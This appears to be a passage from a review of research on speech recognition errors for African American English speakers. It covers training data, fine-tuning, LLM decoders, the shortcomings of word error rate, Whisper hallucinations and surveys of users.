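Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 study by Deas, Vente and colleagues, which found that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections used to pretrain language models. Common filters for low-quality text also remove AAE more often than mainstream English. Many people who speak AAE write mainstream English, so these figures are weak evidence about speech, but they matter for recognizers that use an LLM as their decoder.

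Mojarad and Tang cite Martin (2022), who found that habitual "be", "done" for completed actions and "ain't" are rare in Fisher, Switchboard, LibriSpeech and TIMIT, four speech collections that developers often use for training or testing. Cunningham and colleagues add that collections that do include African American English often treat it as uniform.

*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* documents the shortage of African American English (AAE) in Google's voice search data. Only 5% of the original training data came from southern states, and a dialect classifier labeled 2% of that as AAE. The researchers then searched several hundred million untranscribed queries and found 8.4 million in AAE from the South and the 70 largest metropolitan areas, or 1.8% of the total. According to the paper, over 30 million people, roughly 9% of the US population,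 use AAE daily.

The classifier may have missed many AAE queries. It found 94.7% of them in a checked sample of 100 queries but only 30.6% in a fuller test set. At the lower rate, the true share of AAE queries would be nearer 5%.

Recognition errors can also worsen the shortage of AAE training data. Researchers at Howard University found little natural AAE in existing speech data because Black users have learned to change their voices when they talk to speech recognition products. A company that retrains its recognizer on recordings of its own users will therefore collect less AAE than those users speak at home.

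More balanced training data may not be enough to close the gap. Mojarad and Tang mention a study of Irish in which a recognizer trained on equal amounts of each dialect still had unequal error rates. The direct test is to add AAE to the training data and measure how error rates change for both groups.

### Fine-tuning on AAE

Google's team ran this test in 2023 by further training (fine-tuning) a finished recognizer with 120 million parameters on the AAE queries that the classifier had found. A larger recognizer transcribed the training queries, and people transcribed the test queries.

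| Fine-tuning data | WER, mainstream (%) | WER, AAE (%) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 6.5 | 25.0% |
| All AAE queries | 5.2 | 6.0 | 15.4% |
| AAE queries from large cities only | 5.4 | 6.3 | 16.7% |
| AAE queries from the South only | 5.5 | 6.1 | 10.9% |

Training on all the AAE queries narrowed the gap from 1.3 points to 0.8 without reducing accuracy for mainstream speakers. Training on southern queries alone produced the smallest relative gap, but partly because the WER for mainstream speech rose. Both groups had lower WERs with the full set.

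The improvement seems to be at least partly acoustic. On two- and three-word phrases that appeared in both test sets, WER fell from 2.1% to 1.8% for AAE and rose from 1.2% to 1.3% for other speech.

The gain was smaller on a second test set, from large cities, where WER fell from 6.6% to 6.4% for AAE and rose from 4.3% to 4.4% for mainstream speech. The same classifier selected both the training and the test queries, so the recognizer was trained on speech much like the test speech. Recognition could have improved less for AAE that the classifier misses. The machine-made training transcripts are another weakness, because the larger recognizer probably made more mistakes on AAE too, and fine-tuning would have passed those mistakes on to the smaller one.

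Fine-tuning a recognizer on one kind of speech can make it worse at recognizing others. *Cross-Language Transfer Learning, Continuous Learning, and Domain Adaptation* (2020) took a recognizer trained on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* and fine-tuned it on CORAAL. Fine-tuning on CORAAL alone greatly increased errors on the newspaper recordings. Mixing the two collections preserved most of the accuracy on the newspaper recordings and reduced accuracy on CORAAL only slightly.

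### Fine-tuning on other speech

Speech that is only similar to AAE can also help. In *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, Coats (2026) fine-tuned six sizes of Whisper on 344 hours of conversational interviews from the American South, which fieldworkers had recorded between 1969 and 1983. Coats tested the models on part of CORAAL and on recordings of southern speakers reading sentences for Common Voice.

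| Whisper size | CORAAL WER before and after (%) | Southern read speech, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 48.0 → 43.2 | 25.3 → 21.1 |
| Base | 36.7 → 35.7 | 12.1 → 16.6 |
| Small | 27.1 → 25.5 | 7.6 → 9.2 |
| Medium | 28.0 → 20.8 | 5.5 → 7.2 |
| Large-v2 | 24.5 → 20.1 | 4.7 → 5.7 |
| Large-v3 | 23.0 → 19.1 | 5.1 → 6.5 |

All six model sizes improved on CORAAL, and five got worse on read speech. Coats suggests that features shared by southern English and AAE helped, such as a single long vowel in words like "time". The CORAAL recordings and the training data are both interviews, so training on casual conversation could also have produced some of the gain.

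Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from transcription style. In Coats's examples, the original Whisper omits "um" and changes "growed" to "grew", while the fine-tuned version keeps both as spoken. CORAAL's transcripts are close to verbatim, so unless the scoring removed fillers, transcribing "um" would lower the WER even if the model recognized other words no more accurately. Keeping "growed", however, is an improvement for anyone who wants a faithful transcript.

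General fine-tuning without dialect speech gave a less encouraging result. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, connected a Whisper encoder to an LLM and trained the connection on 100 hours of English from Common Voice. They compared this system with one that also had LoRA, a set of small trainable layers added to the otherwise fixed LLM.

| Fair-Speech WER (%) | Without LoRA | With LoRA | Change |
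|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.2 | 24.4 | −10% |
| White | 20.6 | 16.6 | −19% |
| Native American | 21.5 | 14.4 | −33% |
| Hispanic | 20.0 | 15.6 | −22% |
| Middle Eastern | 23.0 | 17.9 | −22% |
| Asian | 13.7 | 11.1 | −19% |
| Pacific Islander | 13.4 | 13.8 | +3% |

Kolluri and colleagues write that every group improved, but their tables show a slight increase in WER for Pacific Islanders. WER for Black speakers fell, but by a smaller percentage than for most other groups, and the Black–white gap grew from 6.6 points to 7.8. These error rates are far above those of Whisper on its own, so the results are evidence about adaptation, not about the quality of current products.

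Studies of second-language speakers found similar patterns. In *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025), ordinary LoRA training helped the more fluent learners but raised the WER of the least fluent by about a fifth. The fine-tuned model often inserted "and" where these learners hesitated, and the word made up 224 of the 295 insertions in transcripts of their speech.

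Changing the training objective can help narrow error rate gaps between groups. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) first fine-tuned a large Whisper model on the ordinary average loss, which cut its WER from 58.3% to 26.7% but left several accents with high error rates. Methods that give more weight to the worst-served groups narrowed the differences further. None of the studies in this group tested such an objective on AAE.

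The results for the two groups of interest can be put side by side:

| Fine-tuning data | AAE or Black speakers, WER (%) | Comparison speech, WER (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE queries, southern test | 6.5 → 6.0 | 5.2 → 5.2 | 1.3 → 0.8 | 1.25 → 1.15 |
| AAE queries, large-city test | 6.6 → 6.4 | 4.3 → 4.4 | 2.3 → 2.0 | 1.53 → 1.45 |
| Common Voice sentences | 27.2 → 24.4 | 20.6 → 16.6 | 6.6 → 7.8 | 1.32 → 1.47 |

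Training on African American English (AAE) data narrowed the gap without closing it, while training on general data lowered errors for both groups but widened the gap. Coats's study doesn't belong in this table because it compares interviews with read sentences. A 2026 study of fine-tuning on a large amount of AAE speech, with matched Black and white test speakers, would be much better evidence than any of these studies.

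### The Howard University and Google dataset

The data for such a study may now exist. In June 2025, Howard University and Google released over 600 hours of recorded AAE speech from speakers in 32 states. That is nearly four times the size of CORAAL, but less than 0.1% of the audio OpenAI used to train Whisper.

The Elevate Black Voices project recruited people at events in several cities. Local Black panelists led discussions about culture, technology and AI, and participants could ask about data privacy. At the end, the team invited them to sign up for three weeks of recording. Volunteers recruited this way may differ from other AAE speakers, but the method reaches people who would not answer an ordinary request for voice data.

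Howard owns the dataset and decides who may license it, while Google can use it to improve its products. Access is at first limited to researchers and institutions within historically Black colleges and universities, but The Hub News' *Howard Collected 600 Hours of Black Speech to Make AI Less Racist* reports that others might get access later. Google's *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* describes this arrangement as a way to make sure the data benefit Black communities.

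The announcements give no error rates for a recognizer trained on the collection, so its effect on the gap is unknown. Because access is restricted, most outside researchers cannot check any improvement that Google reports. It would help if Howard kept some speakers' recordings out of all training and let developers submit recognizers for testing on them.

### Language-model decoders

Besides the data, developers can change the design. One worry about using an LLM as a decoder is that it has read mostly standard English and could "correct" AAE into it. The April 2026 benchmark of nine models found no sign that such decoders widen ethnic gaps, according to Ginjala and colleagues. Their evidence is the max/min ratio, and other measures give a less tidy picture:

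| Fair-Speech results | Three Whisper models | Five models with an LLM decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Max/min ratio | 3.1 to 4.0 | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| WER for Black speakers (%) | 10.2 to 18.6 | 8.5 to 13.4 |
| Black–white difference (points) | 0.8 to 8.1 | 3.4 to 8.0 |
| Black–white ratio | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1.3 to 3.7 |

The LLM decoders do not appear to have made recognition worse for Black speakers, whose lowest error rates came from a model of this type. Their Black–white ratios are higher than Whisper's in this benchmark, but that comparison depends on Whisper's high and unexplained error rates for white speakers. In Meta's 2024 test, the ratio for Whisper was 3.8 for the small model and 2.4 for the large one, about the same as for the Qwen and Canary models in 2026.

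Fair-Speech may also be too easy a test of this worry, and CORAAL would be a better one. Speakers have few chances to use a null copula or habitual "be" in a short command, such as a request for a song, and those features are where a preference for standard English would cause the most errors.

On 511 Common Voice recordings of Indian-accented English, the decoder in the largest Whisper model inserted 495 words that the speakers had not said.

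| Whisper model | WER (%) | Substitution rate (%) | Insertion rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6 | 12.92 | 3.22 |
| Medium | 13.2 | 9.99 | 1.53 |
| Large-v3 | 19.0 | 8.32 | 9.62 |

On the Indian-accented recordings, the largest model substituted the fewest words but had the highest WER. If its insertion rate had matched the medium model's 1.53%, its WER would have been about 10.9%, the lowest of the three. The largest model's insertion rate was only 0.96% for US accents and 0.52% for Canadian ones. All five LLM-based models had insertion rates below 3.1% on the Indian-accented recordings.

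Loops, in which the decoder repeats a phrase, accounted for 43% of the inserted words, and another 48% were mostly harmless function words. The remaining 9% changed the meaning, as when Whisper transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". A loop can add dozens of words to a single transcript, so a few recordings may account for much of the 9.62%, and the figure doesn't mean that one sentence in ten contained invented text.

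### Compression and luck in training

An LLM decoder cannot easily handle every short window of audio, so most designs merge windows first. Granite-Speech, for example, uses a component called a Q-former to reduce every 15 encoder frames to 3 vectors. Heavier compression makes the model faster but may discard details of pronunciation.

Ginjala and colleagues compared three LLM-based models of about two billion parameters. Across accents, the max/min ratio rose with compression, from 1.82 for Qwen to 2.00 for Canary and 3.30 for Granite. Across ethnic groups, however, Granite had the lowest ratio (2.53), followed by Qwen (3.03) and Canary (3.47). The researchers suggest that accents depend on fine phonetic detail that compression destroys, while the patterns relevant to ethnicity may survive it. But the models also had different encoders and training data, and three models are too few to separate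 these influences.

Five months later, part of the team (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) tested compression under controlled conditions in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned the smaller Granite model on 460 hours of audiobooks at five levels of compression. They repeated the training with different random seeds, numbers that set random choices such as the order of the recordings and ideally should not affect the results.

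They measured the gap as

normalized gap = (highest group WER − lowest group WER) / overall WER

In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnic gap and compression for 8.3%. For the accent gap, the shares were 91.0% and 1.1%, although that result was not statistically significant. Compression mattered more for gaps by gender and age. The earlier finding about accents may therefore reflect a difference between the three models other than compression.

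Six training runs that differed only in their random seed produced models whose WER for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points. On a standard audiobook test, the same models were within 0.04 points of one another, so a developer using that test would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

With 960 hours of more varied audiobooks, the seed no longer dominated most comparisons. Every run started from components that IBM had already trained at one compression level, so the study did not test models built from scratch at other levels.

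Ginjala and colleagues estimate that, with 460 hours of training data, the normalized gaps from two single training runs must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed ordinary variation between seeds. In the LoRA experiment, which used one seed throughout, the normalized gap rose by only 0.11, from 0.64 to 0.75. That increase could be partly due to chance, though the threshold comes from another model and may not apply. However, the Black–Asian ratio was higher with LoRA in every version of the system that Kolluri and colleagues tried.

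Those versions differed in how many layers of the Whisper encoder remained. Developers prune a model, or remove layers from it, to reduce the computing power it needs. Removing 2 of the 32 layers lowered the overall WER slightly, from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. A company that checks only the overall WER could therefore release this pruned model as an improvement. Removing eight layers raised the WER to 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers. The gap between the two groups grew from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, although the ratio of their WERs fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92.

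### Noise, silence and missing audio

Ginjala and colleagues also damaged the recordings in 12 ways to test whether bad audio widens the gaps. When they silenced 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, the max/min ratio between ethnic groups fell by 21% to 64% for every model, because transcripts became poor for all groups. The larger Qwen model's overall WER, for example, rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. Strong noise also lowered the ratio for most models.

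Milder damage to the recordings sometimes widened the gaps instead, especially between accents. With moderate background noise, the larger Qwen model's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell slightly for Canadian ones. Its accent ratio rose from 1.82, the lowest of the nine models, to 2.96. Adding a stretch of silence raised the small Whisper model's accent ratio from 3.23 to 15.0, mainly because its WER for African accents quadrupled. The effect was erratic, however, and longer silences brought the ratio most of the way back down.

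Decoder design affected the errors models made on damaged audio. With 30% of the audio missing, the small Whisper model inserted 51,797 words, while the larger Qwen model inserted 1,353. Repetitive loops accounted for 86% of the Whisper model's insertions. The Granite models looped much more than Qwen, a difference Ginjala and colleagues attribute to compression.

They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate any of these design effects from differences in training data. This is a serious limitation, since a model with an LLM decoder may do better on some accent only because its developers had more recordings of it. They also note that LLMs may have been trained on the sentences in Common Voice and LibriSpeech, which come from Wikipedia and old books. They take the continuing gap for Black speakers as evidence against this, but that gap was measured on Fair-Speech, whose speakers made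 up their own commands, so it cannot show whether the models memorized sentences from the other two datasets.

### Sixteen recognizers from 2021 to 2025

Metzger and colleagues studied change over time directly by running 16 recognizers, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent (mainstream US or southern British English) with the accent that had the highest average WER. The recordings are mainly of second-language speakers and of accents from the British Isles. None of the sets was made to represent AAE, so the results apply to Black Americans only by analogy. Choosing the accent with the highest WER also makes the gaps larger than they are for most accents.

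The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. Metzger and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between release date and gap, where −1 would mean that each new system had a smaller gap than all the earlier ones. The gap narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets, the British and Irish accents (−0.75) and one set of scripted sentences by second-language speakers (−0.60). In the British and Irish set, the gap widened again with the latest releases and ended at its four-year average.

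With 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be significant. The test could therefore have missed a modest decline in the other six sets, but the data rule out a steady, rapid one.

Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks, cases where a newer system did worse than an older one. Their measure, mean degradation, takes every pair of systems, keeps only the pairs in which the later system has the higher WER, and averages the increases. Suppose four systems have these WERs:

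| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Increases | Mean degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent A | 30% | 20% | 35% | 15% | 5 and 15 points | 10 points |
| Accent B | 6% | 4% | 7% | 3% | 1 and 3 points | 2 points |

For both accents, only the third system is worse than earlier ones. For accent A, it is 5 points worse than the first and 15 points worse than the second, an average of 10 points.

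The results for the eight sets were:

| Recordings | Minority accent | Mean degradation (points) | Standard accent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, scripted | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR-83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSTAR, human rights declaration | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
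| ALLSTAR, hearing test 1 | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSTAR, hearing test 2 | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1 | 2.7 |

Setbacks were larger for the minority accent in every set, and the difference was significant in six. Metzger and colleagues attribute this to how developers test their systems. Of 61 evaluations in the technical reports for these systems, only 12 used recordings chosen to include varied accents. Developers could therefore miss a setback for Nkore speakers, although they would notice at once if a new model got worse at mainstream US English.

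That explanation is plausible, but mean degradation would be larger for minority accents even without it. In the made-up example, accent A's error rates are always five times accent B's, so its mean degradation is also five times as large, even though both accents' error rates change by the same proportion. Measuring degradation as a percentage would show whether performance degrades more for minority accents than their higher error rates imply.

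The largest setback, 65 points for Nkore speakers, came between a version of Whisper and the next system on the list, Meta's MMS. Meta built MMS separately from Whisper, to cover more than 1,000 languages. The comparison shows that a newer model is not always better for a given accent, but few users would have experienced that setback.

### Will scale close the gap?

Many developers expect larger models and more data to solve the problem without special effort, and some evidence supports this. On Fair-Speech, the larger Whisper and Qwen models made fewer errors for Black speakers than the smaller ones, and the raw gap between Black and white speakers was much narrower for Meta's larger recognizer than for its smaller one. On Coats's CORAAL recordings, WER fell from 48.0% with the smallest version of Whisper to 23.0% with the largest.

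However, every model in the 2026 benchmark performed worse for Black speakers than for its best-served group, and Metzger and colleagues found no reliable decline for most accents. In Mojarad and Tang's tests, individual AAE features also reduced the performance of larger models about as much as that of smaller ones.

A simple model shows how both could be right. Suppose a group's WER falls with its hours of training speech h according to

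WER = c × h^(−a)

where c and a are constants, the same for everyone. If AAE makes up a share s of the data, the ratio of the two WERs is

((1 − s) / s)^a

This ratio does not depend on the total number of hours, so with s = 0.02 and a = 0.2, the WER for AAE is about 2.2 times as high whether the developer has a thousand hours or a million. Collecting ten times as much data of the same kind would lower both error rates by 37%, for example from 11% to 6.9% for AAE speakers and from 5% to 3.2% for other speakers. The difference would shrink from 6 points to 3.8, but the ratio would stay the same. Raising s to 0.09, the share of AAE speakers in the population, would lower the ratio to about 1.6.

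Real recognizers do not follow this formula exactly, because they also learn about AAE from other speech. The larger Qwen model reduced errors by a greater percentage for Black speakers than for white speakers, which the formula does not predict. But the formula explains why Black users can get far fewer errors than in 2020 and still get about three times as many as white users, as they did with that Qwen model. It also suggests that collecting more AAE speech will lower the ratio of Black to white error rates more than collecting more speech of every kind.

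There is less evidence about the commercial services that most people use. Scott and colleagues tested four of them, but in 2022. Metzger and colleagues included Google's Chirp 3, from October 2025, but used no AAE recordings. Running the CORAAL snippets from the 2020 audit through the current versions of the same five services would show how much they have improved. But because CORAAL is public, some developers may have trained on it, so a low error rate would need to be confirmed on AAE recordings that none of the systems were trained on.

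## What word error rates do and do not show about harm to users

WER gives every word the same weight, but some words matter far more than others. If a doctor dictates "do not take the blue pill", a recognizer that leaves out "not" gets the same WER as one that leaves out "the", although only the first error reverses the instruction.

| Transcript | Missing word | WER |
|---|---|---|
| do not take blue pill | the | 1/6 = 0.17 |
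| do take the blue pill | not | 1/6 = 0.17 |

A word error rate (WER) gap between Black and white speakers shows that one group gets more errors, but not which words are wrong or what happens as a result. A missing "the" is harmless, but a patient who follows a transcript that drops "not" from "do not take this pill" will do what the doctor warned against.

A short sound such as "mm-hm" for yes or "uh-uh" for no can be a speaker's whole answer. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical uses, reports that Google's and Amazon's systems misrecognized such sounds in over 90% of cases. The 2020 audit removed "mhm" from its transcripts before scoring, so it would not have counted a missed "mhm" as an error, even when it meant yes.

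Systems with similar WERs can differ in how often they get important words wrong. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, December 2026) describes a benchmark of 300 recordings of workplace speech with 1,482 critical values, such as email addresses, dates and account numbers. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet 78.8%, a difference of about 126 values. The two measures can also rank systems in opposite orders. In results from the testing company Vals AI, a model from AssemblyAI had 94.5% word accuracy and preserved 77.1% of the critical values, while one from Microsoft had 89.6% word accuracy and preserved 80.7%.

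Voice Code Bench does not compare groups of speakers, so it cannot show whether Black users lose more of these values than white users do.

### Alternatives to WER

Researchers can score transcripts in at least four other ways, each of which can have a dialect bias of its own.

| Measure | What it captures | How dialect bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Entity accuracy | Whether names, numbers and addresses are right | The test may leave out names that are common among Black Americans |
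| Meaning-based score | Whether the transcript still means what the speaker said | The language model that compares the meanings may misread AAE grammar |
| Task completion | Whether the user reached the right contact, song or address | Users may succeed only after repeating themselves or changing how they speak |
| Human rating | Whether readers find the transcript accurate or usable | Raters who don't know AAE may prefer a wrong sentence in mainstream English |

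A meaning-based score could miss errors involving habitual "be". If a recognizer changes "I be in my office by 7:30" to "I'll be in my office by 7:30", a statement about a habit becomes a promise about one day. A language model that treats habitual "be" as a grammatical mistake might rate the two sentences as equivalent. An entity score would give full credit because "7:30" is correct. WER would still count one error in seven words.

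Voice Code Bench uses a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to decide whether a reader could recover each value from the transcript. Zhong and Bezzam published the exact model version and the scoring rules, so others can rerun the test. Researchers would have to compare such a model's decisions with those of AAE speakers to find out whether it handles AAE properly.

### Studies that use WER and another measure

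Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, measured entity accuracy and ran a simulated task. They asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by the name of a San Francisco boulevard, for 29 boulevards. On average, 15 recognizers got 44% of the names wrong. The largest Whisper model had a WER of 14% but got 27% of the names wrong. Part of that difference arises because every recording starts with two easy words, which lower the WER.

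The recognizers got 64% of the names right for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for people with another primary language. The 46% figure probably covers only the ten participants who did not list English, since the overall average would otherwise have been lower.

To estimate the consequences of transcription errors, Zhou and colleagues entered transcripts from a small Whisper model into Google Maps and measured how far each result was from the intended street. The average distance was 1.26 miles for English speakers and 2.4 miles for the others. These averages exclude the 9% of recordings for which Google Maps found no location. Google Maps corrected some misspellings, such as "Alemony" for "Alemany", as a real dispatch system might. For someone waiting for a taxi, these distances are more informative than an error rate, but the study involved no real passengers and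 compared speakers by language, not race.

The closest comparison of Black and white speakers comes from home health care. In *Decoding disparities* (2024), Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues recorded nurses' visits to patients in New York City and scored 860 patient utterances.

| Median WER (%) | Black patients | White patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general version | 50 | 33 | 0.016 |
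| Amazon, medical version | 54 | 37 | 0.0012 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 75 | 72 | 0.66 |

Both Amazon systems made more errors on proper nouns, including names and medical terms, for white patients than for Black patients, the reverse of the overall WER gap. The recordings contained only 21 medical terms, such as "Tylenol", and 52 other proper nouns, so one patient with several unusual names could have produced this result. Still, it shows that a group with a higher WER does not necessarily have more errors on the words that matter most.

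Zolnoori and colleagues also counted words in psychological categories, such as emotion, and compared the counts from the human and machine transcripts. For Black patients, the Amazon systems' counts were furthest off for emotional words. This could matter because the team wants to use such transcripts to predict which patients are at risk.

The study recruited 35 Black and white patients, but the scored utterances came from only five Black and five white patients. The p-values appear to have been calculated as if the utterances were independent, so they are probably too small. Some errors on short utterances occurred because software assigned correctly recognized words to the wrong speaker. Utterance length probably does not explain the gap, since both groups averaged about 13 words per utterance.

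Zolnoori and colleagues contradict themselves on filler words such as "um". They report higher error rates for Black patients in their results but better recognition for Black patients in their discussion. The clinical review mentioned earlier repeats the finding of higher error rates, and *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* also cites the study as evidence of racial disparities, but both citations rest on the same ten patients.

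### Invented text

Hallucinations can do more damage than ordinary errors because they are fluent, so readers may not notice them. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in spring 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each recording twice, looked for extra text that differed between the two transcripts, and checked those cases by hand.

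In one study, Whisper invented text when transcribing 187 recordings, or 1.4% of those tested. In 38% of the hallucinated transcripts, the invented text was harmful because it described violence, made up facts about people, or imitated an authority, for example with a fake web link. When one speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". WER would count each of these words the same as any other wrong word. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, by Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, also warns that WER often fails to reveal fabricated text.

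The hallucination rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for people without it, and recordings with longer pauses had more hallucinations. The study provides little evidence about race because only 27 of the 437 speakers were Black. In its regression, their estimated odds of a hallucination were 0.88 times those of white speakers, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.35 to 2.2. The true rate for Black speakers could therefore be much lower than for white speakers or twice as high.

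These figures describe an old version of Whisper. In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. In the spring tests, a recording that triggered a hallucination in one run did so in the other about 80% of the time, so chance does not explain the drop. Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies and found no comparable text. They concluded that hallucination was specific to OpenAI, but the comparison was biased against Whisper because they had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed.

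*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found the same problem in three other recognizers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, which wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. WER is undefined for such files because the reference transcript has no words to divide by, so researchers count how often the system writes any text.

For Whisper large-v3, the results vary widely.

Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) found that Whisper wrote words for 61.9% of silent clips, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips with other sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports a rate of 86.8% on test audio without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues found a rate of 40.3%.

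These rates are not comparable with the 1.4% from 2023, because most recordings that people want transcribed are mostly speech. Zolkepli also searched real recordings for two signs of failure: repetitive loops and words transcribed where a detector found no speech. These signs appeared in 54.7% of clips from noisy online videos, 2.9% of clips from meetings, and 0.4% of clips from podcasts and videos already trimmed to the speech.

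Suppressing invented text can also delete real speech. One fine-tuned Whisper model in Zolkepli's tests wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips but recovered 41.1% of phrases spoken by people or synthetic voices, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a Whisper setup with a speech detector that discarded audio lost 39.1% of whispered words. The trade-off is avoidable, since Zolkepli's best model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases.

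Audio in which no one speaks cannot show whether Black users get more invented text than white users. Testing this would require recordings of both groups with similar pauses and background noise.

### What users report

Researchers have studied recognizers much more than the people who use them. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on AAE and similar varieties, of which 31 came from machine learning and language processing and 11 from human-computer interaction.

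Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 Black users to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Errors frustrated 23 of them, and 28 had changed how they spoke to get better results. Asked whether they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, 15 of the 28 who answered agreed and nine disagreed. Several participants felt that companies had not made the technology for people like them.

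The share of participants who changed their speech, 93%, is not a good estimate for Black users in general, because Mengesha and colleagues chose only people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors. The study also had no white participants, and the researchers acknowledge that some problems, such as calling the wrong contact, might be equally common for other users.

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed a larger group between 2023 and 2025. They recruited 494 people and analyzed answers from 215 who spoke an underrepresented dialect and used voice technology regularly. The participants came from Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson, and answered in an interview or online. Most of those in Atlanta were Black.

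| Participants who reported each experience (%) | Atlanta (86 people) | All sites (215 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion | 44.2 | 53.5 |
| Feeling self-conscious about their speech | 17.4 | 27.4 |
| Repeating themselves after an error | 87.2 | 82.8 |
| Stopping use of the technology after an error | 47.7 | 49.8 |

In Atlanta, 58.1% also changed how they spoke. One participant there reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". Many blamed themselves for errors even though they knew developers had not designed the systems for their speech. Three quarters of those who answered were still willing to contribute voice samples to improve recognition.

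Liang and Wassink go too far in describing the 49.8% as having completely stopped using speech recognition. The question was about how people cope when a system fails, and all participants were regular users. Many may have given up on one task and tried again the next day.

The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so it also cannot show how much of the burden comes from dialect. Speakers of any dialect might repeat a command that a phone gets wrong. The interviews are better evidence because participants described changes specific to their dialect or race. One Gulf Coast participant, for example, used a "white voice" with Siri.

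### How accommodation hides errors

Users sometimes change how they speak so that a recognizer will understand them, which linguists call accommodation. Accommodation can lower the measured WER while users still do the extra work. Suppose someone dictates a six-word message and the recognizer gets three words wrong. The user repeats it slowly, without any dialect features, and the WER falls from 50% to zero.

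| What the researcher scores | Errors | Reference words | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the message the user sends | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Both attempts | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |

If a user has to say a message twice before it is transcribed correctly, a company that evaluates only successful messages would find no problem. Users who give up altogether disappear from later data, which can also make the average word error rate look better.

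People may also adjust their speech when recording public test sets. The people in Fair-Speech knew they were recording voice commands, and many Black users speak differently to a device than to a friend. If the Black speakers in Fair-Speech did this, the gap on Fair-Speech is smaller than it would be for their everyday speech. Researchers could measure the burden on users by recording the same people talking to a friend and to a device, counting their attempts and corrections, and timing each task.

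### Documented and plausible harm

Researchers use the term "quality-of-service harm" for what happens when a product works less well for one group than for another. Extra errors, repeated commands and frustration are documented harms of this kind. There is much less evidence on whether recognition errors change a diagnosis, a court case or a hiring decision.

| Setting | What researchers measured | Plausible harm they did not measure |
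|---|---|---|
| Home-care nursing | More errors for five Black patients than for five white patients | Missed symptoms or wrong medication |
| Taxi requests | Longer distances from the intended street in a simulation, by language group | Actual delays and costs for passengers |
| Police recordings | Error rates by race, sex, age and accent in staged recordings | Wrong evidence or a delayed response |
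| Job interviews | Nothing; *Careless Whisper* only argues that harm is possible | Rejection because of a faulty transcript |

The police row refers to the tests by Wang and colleagues, who collected over 300 hours of speech from more than 2,300 native English speakers. Participants read texts such as the Miranda warning, acted out conversations between officers and civilians, or described events such as a car accident. Some used body cameras outdoors. These recordings are closer to police work than audiobooks are, but real stops involve fear, shouting and people talking over one another, and no one's case depended on the test transcripts.

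*Careless Whisper* argues that software may transcribe a job candidate's video interview and another program may then score the candidate from the text. A violent sentence invented by the transcription software could lower that score without the candidate finding out. New York City requires fairness audits of automated hiring tools, but an audit of final scores might not reveal that transcription caused a disparity. This mechanism is credible, but the study did not follow any applicants.

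### How accurately people transcribe AAE

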